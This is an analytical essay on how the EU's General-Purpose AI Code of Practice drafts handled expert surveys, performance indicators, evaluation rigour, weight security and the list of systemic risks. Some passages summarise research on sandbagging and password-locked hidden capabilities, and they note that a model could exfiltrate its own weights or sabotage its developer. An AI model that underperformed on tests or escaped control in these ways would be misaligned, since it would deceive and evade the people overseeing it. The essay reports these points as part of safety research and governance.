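| Risk-focused governance | 59–79% | Chief risk officer, risk or audit committee, internal audit | Clear responsibilities, resources, risk culture |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | Thresholds set by the company | Thresholds set by the company |
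| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Suggested | Listed as an example, for use where necessary |

All eight have some counterpart in the second draft, but this is weak evidence that the survey had an influence, because most already had one in the first draft, which the chairs finished before the survey was public. The changes between the two drafts are better evidence, and they are mixed. The experts gave their highest rating to incident reporting, in a version that included near misses. The first draft mentioned near misses in one place, but in the second the chairs only encouraged companies to report them. The chairs also spelled out when a company could do without outside assessors, which CSIS calls probably the most notable change in industry's favour.

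Governance is the one area where the text moved closer to the survey. The experts had rated a package of risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision. The second draft includes the first three as ways for a company to show that it has allocated responsibility properly. But the chairs attribute the additions to stakeholder suggestions, and they cite a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors that has long described such arrangements. Uuk and colleagues had also taken their measures from existing literature, so the survey and the draft probably drew on common sources.

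### Did the survey come too late?

The preprint went online in December, after the 28 November deadline and around the time the chairs were finishing the second draft. It could still have influenced the draft, because the manuscript existed two weeks before the deadline and a registered participant could have attached a short summary to a reply. The Commission keeps the replies confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone did. At least one of the 13 people writing the Code knew the study well, because Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright, was a co-author. According to a footnote, the work began before he joined the drafting and had nothing to do with it.

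Anyone could cite the paper by the 15 January deadline, so the third draft was the first it could have influenced through ordinary channels. As the table shows, the chairs kept most of the eight measures in some form, narrowed the whistleblowing commitment and still let companies set their own thresholds. No rule in the third draft clearly follows from the survey.

The study's design explains this better than its date does. The experts had to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, but those were the points in dispute. Companies complained that there were too few qualified assessors and that mandatory outside assessment would be burdensome, and they feared it would turn into a system of prior approval. That 62% to 87% of experts believe in well-run audits does not answer any of these complaints. The survey measured opinions and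 could not show whether the measures work, and only six people, or 7.9% of the sample, came from industry, so a company that disliked the results could easily dismiss them. The paper gave the chairs some reassurance that they had chosen sensible subjects, but little help in writing the clauses.

The survey took five months to go from the California workshop to a finished manuscript. Another team that reached the workshop stage on the day the first draft came out, and worked at the same speed, would have finished in mid-April 2025, about two weeks after the last chance to comment on any draft.

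### The arrival of the KPIs

The most noticeable new feature of the second draft was the set of key performance indicators (KPIs) that the chairs had promised in November. CSIS reports that each measure had its own KPI, but many in fact had none, which the chairs attributed to lack of time. They called the KPIs preliminary and labelled most of those on systemic risk "potential". Another sign of haste is that the same KPI on protecting model weights appears under two measures and does not fit the second.

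The commitment on collecting evidence about a model's risks has 16 KPIs, all with numerical targets. For example:

- For the highest risk tiers, a company should spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest internal project outside safety. For lower tiers the target was 33%.
- Exploratory safety research should take up 10% of all research hours, or none at small companies and those that release only open-source models.
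- Of the evaluations that a company reports for the highest tier, 80% should be state of the art.
- A larger company should share its guidance on good practice with ten relevant parties.

The first of these quantifies how much effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. If they make little effort, they will report that the model is safer than it is. A company that has hundreds of engineers improving a product and two testing it for dangerous abilities will probably miss some of those abilities. Nobody could directly measure how much the testers had missed, so the chairs proposed to measure their effort instead.

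The drafters knew the danger of using hours of work as a proxy for the quality of the work. One of their drafting principles, in the same document, is that measures and KPIs should be robust against circumvention and avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics".

### How a company could hit the target and miss the point

Suppose a company's largest product project takes 40,000 engineering hours, and its staff spend 6,000 hours on elicitation for the highest risk tier. That is 15% of the project's hours, far below the target of 75%. The company could comply by adding 24,000 hours of elicitation. It could also comply without any more testing by dividing the product project, on paper, into five projects of 8,000 hours each. Its largest project outside safety would then take 8,000 hours, and the 6,000 hours of elicitation would equal 75% of that.

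The indicator could also give better work a lower score. If a team automates part of its elicitation and finds more of the model's abilities in half the time, its score falls by half.

Targets based on percentages of evaluations have a similar weakness. A company with ten evaluations, six of them state of the art, scores 60% and misses the 80% target. If it leaves three of the weaker tests out of its report, it has six out of seven, or 86%. The AI Office then sees less evidence, and the missing tests may be the ones with awkward results. The target for exploratory research would be even easier to meet, since a company could relabel routine safety work as exploratory.

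Percentage targets could also make it unclear what companies had committed to. The measure on rigour committed them to ensuring that their evaluations had high validity, with exceptions for exploratory work, but the matching KPI required this in only 75% of the evaluations they used as evidence. If one evaluation in five was poor, a company would meet the KPI but might still have broken its commitment. Where the target was 100%, the KPI mostly repeated the measure.

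### Why the chairs dropped them

The chairs removed the key performance indicators (KPIs) from the European Commission's third draft of 11 March 2025 and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code either. They were free to do this because the Act calls for indicators only "as appropriate".

The chairs give the reason measure by measure in their change notes. In six of the notes on risk analysis, they write that the KPIs were "vulnerable to specification gaming". Specification gaming is an AI research term for a system satisfying the literal terms of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. A standard example is a game-playing program that collects points by going round in circles and never finishes the race. The chairs applied the term to companies, which shows that they thought about the problem as AI researchers would. The general point, that a measure stops being reliable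 once people have a reason to aim at it, is much older, and economists know it as Goodhart's law.

The chairs give a different explanation for the elicitation hours KPI. They say that counting hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many companies and would not have been sufficient anyway. They do not cite gaming, although this KPI is perhaps the easiest to game.

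The chairs replaced the KPIs with stricter reporting duties. A company would have to describe its elicitation work for each evaluation, and larger companies would also have to explain why the evaluation was valid and reproducible. Officials can spot flaws in a written explanation that a percentage would have hidden, but only if the AI Office has enough people who understand the tests. The chairs also revived "systemic risk indicators", numbers that track how close a model is to a dangerous tier. These measure the model, whereas most of the evaluation KPIs had measured the company's activity. In the copyright chapter, where many of the KPIs had only recorded whether a document or contact point existed, the chairs turned several into ordinary rules.

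### Industry's objection

Companies disliked the KPIs for their own reasons. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls the rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". It complains that staff would be writing reports when they should be working on the product and its safety. It argues that the KPIs "set perverse incentives" and that the Code should state its aims without prescribing how to reach them.

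This combines two objections that call for different remedies. If an indicator is easy to game, the chairs should look for a better one. If the objection is that Brussels should not tell a company how to organise its engineers, a better indicator would not help, and may be worse because the company cannot get round it. Removing all the KPIs satisfied both groups of critics, so it is not clear from the removal alone which objection carried more weight.

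The change notes suggest that both did. The chairs write that the KPIs on sharing tools "might have created perverse incentives", which is close to the position paper's language, though the phrase is too common to prove a connection. Their remark about company size and structure is closer to the complaint about prescription. They say explicitly that they replaced specific security measures with a general goal "in response to feedback about the prescriptiveness" of the earlier text. They also dropped the fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations.

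Caroli, writing for CSIS, conceded that the rule on elicitation effort might sound very prescriptive, but thought a responsible company should accept it as a matter of course. She was more critical of a clause asking companies to consider hiring extra engineers so that sharing their tools would not overload their safety researchers. She called it laudable but very intrusive, and feasible for large companies at best. The chairs softened it slightly in the third draft, asking larger companies to consider assigning "appropriate numbers" of staff.

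### Could research have supplied better indicators?

A better indicator of elicitation would measure what the testers found. For example, a company could check whether its testers discover a known ability that other researchers have hidden in a model, or compare its own estimate of a model's capabilities with what outsiders get out of the same model over the next six months. Both measures would be harder to satisfy by reorganising a project on paper. They would also need trials at several companies before a regulator could attach a target to them, since a hidden ability may be much easier or much harder to find than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

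Under the KPI that came closest, other parties should have reproduced half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier. Reproduction is a check on quality, but a company could choose its simplest tests to be reproduced, and a flawed test can produce the same wrong result each time.

The chairs cite no study of how to score the quality of an evaluation, beside the KPIs or in the notes on their removal. They seem to have regarded the subject as unfinished. In the third draft they describe the state of the art in assessing systemic risk as "under-developed" and list research on the "evaluation of model evaluations" among the exploratory work that companies could do. A research group with a tested indicator ready in November 2024 would have had a good opportunity to propose it, because respondents were asked for KPIs on the form and a short definition with a target would have fitted the space.

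A group that started work only after seeing the KPIs published on 19 December had until 15 January to propose better ones. Eight weeks after that deadline, the chairs announced that the final Code would have no KPIs.

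## Which evaluation research shows in the third draft?

In the third draft, the chairs arranged risk assessment as a sequence of steps. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and trains its model in stages. It works out how the model could cause harm, tests it, and compares the results with the limit it set. NQA's *EU*, a news item from a certification body, had announced the draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out on 11 March, which gave the chairs about three weeks longer than planned to write it.

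Most of the evaluation science in these steps was already in the second draft. The European Commission published that draft on 19 December 2024, so the research behind most of the evaluation rules must date from 2024 or earlier. The chairs name only two pieces of research in the third draft. They take the protection levels for model weights from RAND and two definitions from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025.

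This example uses an imaginary company and invented numbers to show how the steps fit together. The company's new model is good at programming, and the risk in question is cyber offence.

### Planning and training

Before training, the company writes its limits into its Safety and Security Framework. For each risk on the mandatory list, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one unacceptable tier, and explain how each tier relates to a harmful outcome. The company builds a test of 200 hacking tasks, five on each of 40 simulated computer networks. It decides that a model able to complete 45% of them without human help would pose an unacceptable risk unless it had safeguards. Because tests can underestimate a model's abilities, the company sets a safety margin of 12 percentage points and treats a model that scores 33% as having reached the tier.

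In the chairs' own example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence, a model fully automates attacks on the scale of a state's cyber organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. They stress that the example only illustrates the structure. But it includes no test or score for deciding whether a model has reached the tier, which suggests that measurable tiers are hard to write.

The company also has to forecast when it will first have a model with the capabilities that define each tier. In the second draft, it had to forecast when a model would reach the tier, which could be defined by an outcome, such as a certain amount of damage. The chairs narrowed the duty after respondents pointed out that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities. The imaginary company can extrapolate the scores of its earlier models, but to predict the cost of ransomware attacks, it would also have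 to know how many criminals will use the model and how well their victims defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction when they called capability tests more dependable than risk estimates, but a respondent could easily have noticed this without reading their paper.

For the forecasts, the chairs suggest comparing successive generations of models or running scaling-law experiments, in which researchers train several smaller models, measure how performance rises with computing power, and extend the curve.

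The company then sets milestones for reassessing the model during training. The third draft keeps the second draft's example of every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute and adds milestones tied to the development process, such as the end of a fine-tuning phase or just before the model gets internet access. A company can also base milestones on results, such as a given test score.

The chairs call these alternatives the biggest addition to the commitment and attribute them to "ongoing technical developments", which they don't specify. They may have been thinking of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to computing for longer before it answered. Older research had also examined gains that a count of training compute misses. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*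 (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and giving a model tools. Most of them improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, at a small fraction of the cost. The new milestones are consistent with that finding, but the only evidence of a link is the shared subject and the timing.

At each milestone, the company has to ask whether the model could foreseeably reach a tier before the next milestone and, if so, have safeguards ready. Suppose a quick version of the hacking test gives scores of 3%, 6% and 12% at three successive milestones. Another doubling would bring the score to 24%, still below 33%. But the company would be unwise to rely on that figure, because the quick test uses neither fine-tuning nor extra tools.

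### From a scenario to a number

For each risk it assesses, the company must write at least one scenario that sets out the pathway to harm and the sources of the risk. In one possible scenario, a criminal group has a few programmers but nobody experienced at breaking into networks. It uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write code that exploits it, move through the network to the backup servers and encrypt everything. Then it repeats the attack on a hundred other hospitals. The sources of risk include the model's skills, its access to tools, the number of willing criminals and the weakness of hospital security.

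The scenario determines what the company should test. The criminals cannot move through a network themselves, so the company needs to find out whether the model can do it unaided. Questions about computer security would reveal little about that.

Scenarios are less new than the chairs' change note suggests. The first draft already required companies to identify pathways to harm, and the second named risk modelling as a way to do it. In the third draft, the chairs made scenarios a separate step and required at least one for each risk. They say they did this to connect risk identification to risk analysis, and because respondents wanted the process explained more clearly. Risk modelling and threat modelling remain optional methods.

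The company next estimates the level of risk. For the risks on the mandatory list, it should try to use systemic risk indicators, such as the share of the 200 tasks that the model completes. The chairs accept several kinds of result: a collection of test scores, a description of what the model would enable an attacker to do, or the probability that the model will cause a given loss in euros. The imaginary company would have to guess how many groups will attempt the attack to calculate that probability, so it uses only the first two.

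### What makes a test rigorous

The chairs list eight kinds of model evaluation. Only task-based evaluations are new since the second draft. The list includes familiar methods such as question sets and human uplift studies, as well as simulations and proxy evaluations, which use harmless tasks that require the same skills as secret or dangerous ones. If a simple but rigorous test rules out a level of risk beyond reasonable doubt, the company does not have to run a more elaborate one.

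The third draft raised the standard of rigour. Under the second draft, companies aimed to have their key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine-learning conference or journal. Under the third, every result they report to the AI Office must be good enough to be accepted by such a conference, or by a scientific journal in the top quarter of its field by impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite the journal. A small company that cannot meet this standard may agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The chairs concede that existing scientific standards "might not be flawless" but consider them a suitable starting point.

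Rigour now has three components. To show *internal validity*, or accuracy within the test, a company can use a large enough sample, measure statistical significance, repeat the test under different conditions, and prove that the model did not see the answers during training. Suppose the imaginary model completes 70 of the 200 tasks, or 35%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200, or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 28% to 42%, so the model appears to be below the 45% tier.

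But the tasks come in groups of five on the same network, and a model that breaks into a network once will probably do so again. If the correlation between tasks on a network is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises to about 5.8 points and the interval widens to between 24% and 46%, so the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the tier. Its 12-point margin just covers this error and leaves almost no room for the other uncertainties that the chairs want a safety margin to reflect.

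In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, recommended correcting the standard error when test questions come in groups. He found that on some popular tests the corrected standard error was more than three times the simple one. The paper appeared in November 2024, before the second draft, in which the chairs first listed significance and statistical power as signs of internal validity. Any statistics textbook covers both, so the chairs may not have taken them from Miller. His more specific advice, the correction for grouped questions, is in neither the second nor the third draft.

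The third draft is more closely connected to research on the quality of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy, Smith and colleagues, 2024) checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most came with no report of statistical significance and no easy way to replicate the results. The chairs' rules address both problems, and Anka Reuel, the paper's lead author, was one of the vice-chairs. She worked on governance rather than testing, but she was among the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for systemic risk, all of whom signed the introduction to these rules.

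*BetterBench* also gives a reason to doubt the chairs' standard of rigour. One of the benchmarks that did badly was MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions published at a major machine-learning conference. If tests with such flaws can pass peer review, meeting a conference's standard is a weaker guarantee of rigour than it sounds. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, which matters little to a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

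*External validity* concerns how the model behaves outside the test. The imaginary company's simulated networks have no security staff who might notice an intruder, so the score may be too high for a well-defended hospital. The company would have to document such differences and involve experts in the field. It should also test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in real products, and in all major European languages where language matters to the risk, although the chairs accept that English may be best for testing programming skills. For the highest levels of risk, the chairs suggest that independent third parties keep some test questions to themselves, which the second draft's list did not include.

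Under the third draft, a company can show that an evaluation is reproducible by securely giving material to the AI Office. This makes sense for a test that could also serve as a guide to hacking, but it means a company could meet the standard without any academic seeing the test. The chairs removed the second draft's criterion of portability, the ease of running an evaluation on other systems, because they thought the rules on reproducibility and on sharing tools already covered it.

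### How hard should the testers try?

The imaginary model completes 22% of the tasks when the testers only write careful prompts, and 35% when they also fine-tune it on examples of successful attacks and give it hacking tools. The company's trigger is 33%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation.

The chairs say elicitation should find the upper limit of what the model can do now or could foreseeably do, minimise the risk that testers draw out too little or that the model deceives them, and match what realistic attackers could get out of it.

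*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) supports the concern that evaluations can draw out too little of a model's ability. The researchers trained models to show some abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered them fully, but it was less reliable when good demonstrations were unavailable. That could be a serious limitation with models that surpass human experts, because nobody could write the demonstrations.

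On deception, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues, 2024) showed that prompts could make leading models do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. Because the researchers told the models to do this, the experiment shows that models can underperform selectively, not that they do so unprompted. The chairs had already named sandbagging and recommended fine-tuning in the second draft. Both papers had been public for months and could have informed that draft, but the text does not connect either of them to a rule.

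The aims can also conflict. The criminals in the scenario can use the model only through the company's website, so they cannot fine-tune it as the testers did. The company might argue that 22% is the right figure for these criminals, and the chairs strengthened that argument by noting that some attackers "might not be able to fully elicit the model". If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, the relevant figure is 35% or more. The company therefore has to judge how well it protects the weights when it decides how to test the model.

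### Who tests the model, and with what access?

Each evaluation team needs several members who have relevant research or engineering experience (such as a PhD or recognised publications), have designed a published or widely used evaluation of the risk, or have worked in a directly relevant field for at least three years. These rules apply to the company's own staff and to outsiders. A former hacker with no degree would qualify for the hacking test, which is sensible because people with that background have relevant expertise.

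The team also needs adequate computing power, engineering support and access to the model. Depending on the test, access can include the ability to fine-tune the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In some cases it includes "white-box" access to the weights and internal computations, although companies should grant the lowest level of access that allows a rigorous test.

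The rules on access resemble the argument of Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems that others could find with white-box access. They also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as training data and internal test results. The chairs list almost the same information in a separate item: model specifications, training data and past assessment results. Together, these similarities make some influence plausible, but "white-box" is an old term in software testing, and testing organisations had their own reasons to ask for more access.

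The chairs give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, but cite no source for the figure. It is a guide rather than a minimum, and a new method or a model that is still changing may need longer.

### Comparing the result with the limit

At 35%, the imaginary model is above the trigger, so the company has to reduce the risk before going ahead. It trains the model to refuse hacking requests, monitors use and limits the strongest features to customers whose identity it has checked, then has to analyse the risk again. Testers who try to get round the safeguards now complete 16 of the 200 tasks, or 8%. The company may judge the risk acceptable, but it still has to consider whether the remaining risk calls for more safeguards and should release the model in stages where necessary. If the score had stayed high, the company could have withheld the model.

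Research on evaluation can make the 35% more trustworthy, but it helps much less with the 45% tier, which the company chose itself. A rival could set its tier at 60% on an easier test and release a more dangerous model while following the same procedure. The second draft would have limited this by putting tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. The chairs removed the phrase because it contradicted their decision to let companies define tiers in different ways. Companies still have to justify their tiers and follow best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or guidance from the AI Office, where these exist.

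### RAND's levels

Anyone who stole the model's weights could remove the company's safeguards by fine-tuning. The chairs rely on RAND for this part of the problem. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways of attacking an AI company to obtain its weights. It also describes five security levels, each designed against a more capable class of attacker. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable state organisations, and SL5 those organisations' top-priority operations.

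RAND's security levels first appear in the second draft but matter more in the third, which requires companies to reach SL3 but lets them choose how. Practices such as encrypting the model weights and checking staff backgrounds remain only as examples. Companies must therefore consult RAND's work to learn what they have to achieve, which makes this the clearest case of research determining the content of a rule.

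The rule is harder to apply above SL3. A company must research and introduce protection in line with SL4 if it foresees attacks by adversaries of that class. But the chairs write, in their example of a cyber-offence tier, that protection at that level does "not yet exist" and is still a subject of research. To comply, a company in that position would have to delay the model or keep its capabilities below the tier, because it could not buy the security it needs.

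The chairs also added the model itself to the list of insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights to outside systems or sabotage the company's work. They give "rogue internal deployment threat models", a phrase from AI safety research, as the reason but name no study.

### Evidence or burden?

The change notes give reasons for many of the changes to these steps, but never give a study's findings as a reason. Some of the reasons concern what anyone can know or measure, and others concern the work involved.

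| Change in the third draft | Reason the chairs give | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of capabilities, no longer of whole tiers | Outcomes are harder to predict | Evidence |
| Safety margins may be qualitative | The practice is still developing | Evidence |
| Comparison of risk with and without safeguards only where appropriate | Some safeguards are part of the model's training | Technical feasibility |
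| More kinds of training milestone | Technical developments | Technical change |
| Separate step for risk scenarios | Respondents wanted a clearer process | Clarity |
| No fixed six-monthly re-evaluation | It could create unnecessary work | Burden |
| Simple tests may suffice | Companies should concentrate on what counts | Burden |
| Results may carry over to "safely derived" models | Companies should not repeat work | Burden |
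| No monitoring after a model's retirement | It is hard to do and a poor use of resources | Burden and feasibility |

The chairs tried to limit how much their work-saving changes would weaken safety. A model counts as "safely derived" only if it comes directly from a model that has passed the whole process, it scores no higher on general benchmarks, and it raises no new risk scenarios. The chairs warned that a wider definition would "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical comments on this one.

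The loss of the six-month cycle is more debatable. Companies would instead update a model's report when they have reason to believe that its risk has changed materially, for instance after a serious incident or a major improvement in testing methods. This spares them from repeating tests on a model whose use hasn't changed. But Davidson and colleagues' work suggests that a model can become more capable after its release, as users find better prompts and tools. A fixed date would catch such gradual changes even without a triggering event. With triggers, the company has to notice the change first, and it has a commercial reason not to look for it. The chairs did add a duty to review the risks continuously.

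The third draft also drops two provisions on outdated evaluations, although tests of AI models often become too easy within a year or two. In the second draft, companies had to review every six months whether their evaluations still worked. The chairs had also given saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum, as an example of methods that were no longer state of the art. The notes do not mention either deletion. An outdated test could still fail the general requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations, or appear on a list of insufficient methods that the AI Office may publish.

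### An "under-developed" state of the art

The chairs admit that the state of the art is "under-developed" and use this to justify requiring companies to look beyond known dangers. Where necessary, companies should research better tests and let experts and lay people search for unexpected flaws. The admission also helps explain the safety margins and the many phrases such as "where possible". In the European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs likewise stress the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility.

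The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the review whose interim edition had preceded the first draft, came to a similar judgement. It describes existing tests as mainly spot checks of how a model behaves in particular situations. It says they often miss hazards, and that they overestimate or underestimate capabilities because test conditions differ from the real world. The report appeared on 29 January 2025, six weeks before the third draft. Comments on the second draft had closed two weeks earlier, so respondents could not have cited it in their written replies, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had led the work on it.

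In the glossary that the European Commission published with the third draft, the chairs credit the report for their definition of "fully open" models and say that their definition of "open-weight" models matches the report's. This shows that a publication released after the comment deadline could still get into the draft if one of the chairs knew it. But these definitions don't concern how to test models. The chairs had already written their rules on internal and external validity in December, so those rules did not come from the report, though its findings on testing may have made the chairs more confident in them or more willing to call the field under-developed.

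If the field is immature, it matters who decides when it has advanced. When the definition of "state of the art" depended on what most AI safety researchers thought, a convincing new paper could have raised the requirements for companies. Under the third draft, industry or the AI Office would first have to accept the paper. That makes a company's duties easier to determine, since nobody has to poll researchers. It also gives the companies that must run the tests a large say in how demanding those tests are, at least until the AI Office writes its own guidance.

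## Why did discrimination and other rights risks leave the mandatory list?

The third draft's testing rules apply in full only to the risks on the mandatory list. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on that list in the first two drafts. In March 2025 the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies have to assess only under certain conditions. Critics of the third draft tended to overlook that most other risks to fundamental rights had never been on the mandatory list.

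### The list in four texts

| Text | Mandatory risks | Other risks, and when they count |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | A company could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research | A company had to consider infrastructure failures, privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other large-scale harms |
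| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control, including automated AI research | Discrimination joins privacy, free expression, abuse material, democratic processes, the environment and others; a company must select such a risk if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
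| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | A company must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole; a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities |

The second list in the third draft is therefore not strictly optional. If a risk on it meets both conditions, the company has to select it and write a scenario for it. But the company decides whether the conditions are met, and it doesn't have to set risk tiers for the risks it selects, because the chairs made tiers compulsory only for the four mandatory risks. It does have to record its selection in its report to the AI Office, so officials can at least see what it left out.

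The discrimination category narrowed before it left the mandatory list. In its comments on the first draft, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected to the word "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It argued that nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to these models, so companies might test too little. It added that European equality bodies had long seen gaps in the list of characteristics the law protects, such as the absence of socio-economic status. In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs kept the word and also limited the category to discrimination that arises from a model's propensities (what it tends to do), leaving out intentional misuse. Their examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and applications that inherit discriminatory patterns from the underlying model.

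Some references to discrimination remain in the third draft. "Discriminatory bias" is still on its list of sources of risk, and harmful manipulation includes exploiting people because of a protected characteristic. A company would have to examine whether its model could help scammers target old people, but not necessarily whether the model ranks women's job applications below men's.

### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" could mean

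The legal case for the move is based on the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that weaker models can cause just as easily is arguably not specific to those capabilities, however serious it is. For example, a fairly primitive language model can rank job applicants unfairly, but it can't plan and carry out a complex cyberattack.

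*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a legal analysis that covers the finished Code, distinguishes three possible readings of what has to be specific.

On the strictest reading, the whole category of harm must be unique to the most advanced models. Discrimination would fail this test, but so would cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, since older models pose some risk of both. The mandatory list would then be nearly empty.

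On a more moderate reading, a risk would qualify if the combined probability and severity of harm were significantly higher for the most advanced models than for other models. Weapons risks would qualify if new models gave attackers much more help than old ones. A risk that is high but roughly equal in both groups would not qualify.

On the widest reading, a capability counts if the most advanced models have it, even if other models have it too. Producing text would count, and discrimination could easily qualify.

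Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the law's definition rests on comparing risk levels. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as such a capability. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the AI Office takes a similarly narrow view of which capabilities count.

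A hypothetical example shows how discrimination could pass or fail this test. Suppose an old model and a new one each screen a million job applicants and treat 5% of them unfairly. Each harms 50,000 people, but the risk fails the test because the new model has not increased it. Now suppose the new model is so capable that employers let it decide ten million applications without human review. At the same error rate, it harms 500,000 people. A regulator could attribute the increase to the model's capabilities, while the company could attribute it to the model's popularity and the employers' carelessness. The definition gives no way to separate these causes.

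Hacker and colleagues also point out that, under this test, a model can lose its status as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even though people use it just as before and it does just as much harm.

### The reply from the Act's own words

Opponents of the move could quote the same definition, which also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They could also quote Recital 110, which mentions discrimination. It would be odd for Parliament and the member states to write these harms into the law if they expected companies to assess little besides weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

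In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT criticised the chairs for adding extra conditions. It said that a rights risk would drop out altogether if it did not arise from whatever made the most advanced models better than others. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from civil society organisations and academics published by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, went further and called the chairs' reading of the Act flawed. Its signatories pointed to Article 51, under which the Commission can classify a model because of its capabilities *or* an equivalent impact.

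I think the argument from fundamental rights rules out a blanket exclusion but is not enough by itself to put discrimination on the list. Under the definition, a risk must have one of the listed kinds of effect and also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 51 helps less than it seems, because it determines which models carry extra duties, while the definition determines which risks those duties cover.

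The chairs were not entirely consistent either. Manipulation stayed on the list, although weaker models can manipulate people too. The chairs connected it to the capability to influence someone over a long conversation, which plausibly links it to advanced models. They could have tried the same with discrimination, for example by limiting it to decisions that only advanced models can make without supervision. They also cannot have excluded discrimination simply because it comes from a propensity, since their definitions of manipulation and loss of control both include propensities.

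Their second legal argument was that other laws were better suited to some of these risks. The change note in the European Commission's third draft calls the risks serious and mentions the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The argument has some merit, because the Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Recital 118 of the AI Act says that when such a platform contains an AI model, the law should presume that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the platform rules do not cover.

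But a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications is not a large platform. The rules on AI systems may apply to the bank's software, but then each bank or software supplier has to look for a bias they all inherited from the same model. The joint letter's signatories replied that the Act makes the model's provider responsible for systemic risks whatever duties other companies have. Their reading of the Act seems right. Overlap with another law is a practical reason for leaving a risk off a list, but the Act's definition of systemic risk makes no exception for such overlap.

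### Did the evidence answer the legal test?

Supporters of a broad list could cite *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), in which Risto Uuk and colleagues analysed 86 relevant documents selected from 1,781. The researchers found 50 sources of risk and sorted the risks into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, also led the survey of experts on safeguards published at about the same time.

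The review appeared in late 2024, so respondents could cite it in their comments on the second draft. It shows that researchers regarded discrimination as a systemic risk, and that a list of four or five risks omits much of what they discussed. But the review covered large-scale threats to societies or economies and did not assess whether each threat was greater with the most advanced models. A literature review can't really establish that unless the studies in it compare models, and a category can get onto such a list because many people worry about it.

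The joint letter relied on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, quoting a passage that describes biased outputs, privacy violations, intimate images and child sexual abuse material as "already well established" harms and refers to new evidence of subtler forms of bias. This is good evidence that the harms are real, but it could almost be used against the signatories in the legal argument, because harms that were well established by January 2025 came largely from models that were no longer the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification", the use of image models to undress people in photographs, as a severe harm from models that were never at the frontier. They argue that the Act should therefore be changed to separate what counts as a systemic risk from which companies should have extra duties.

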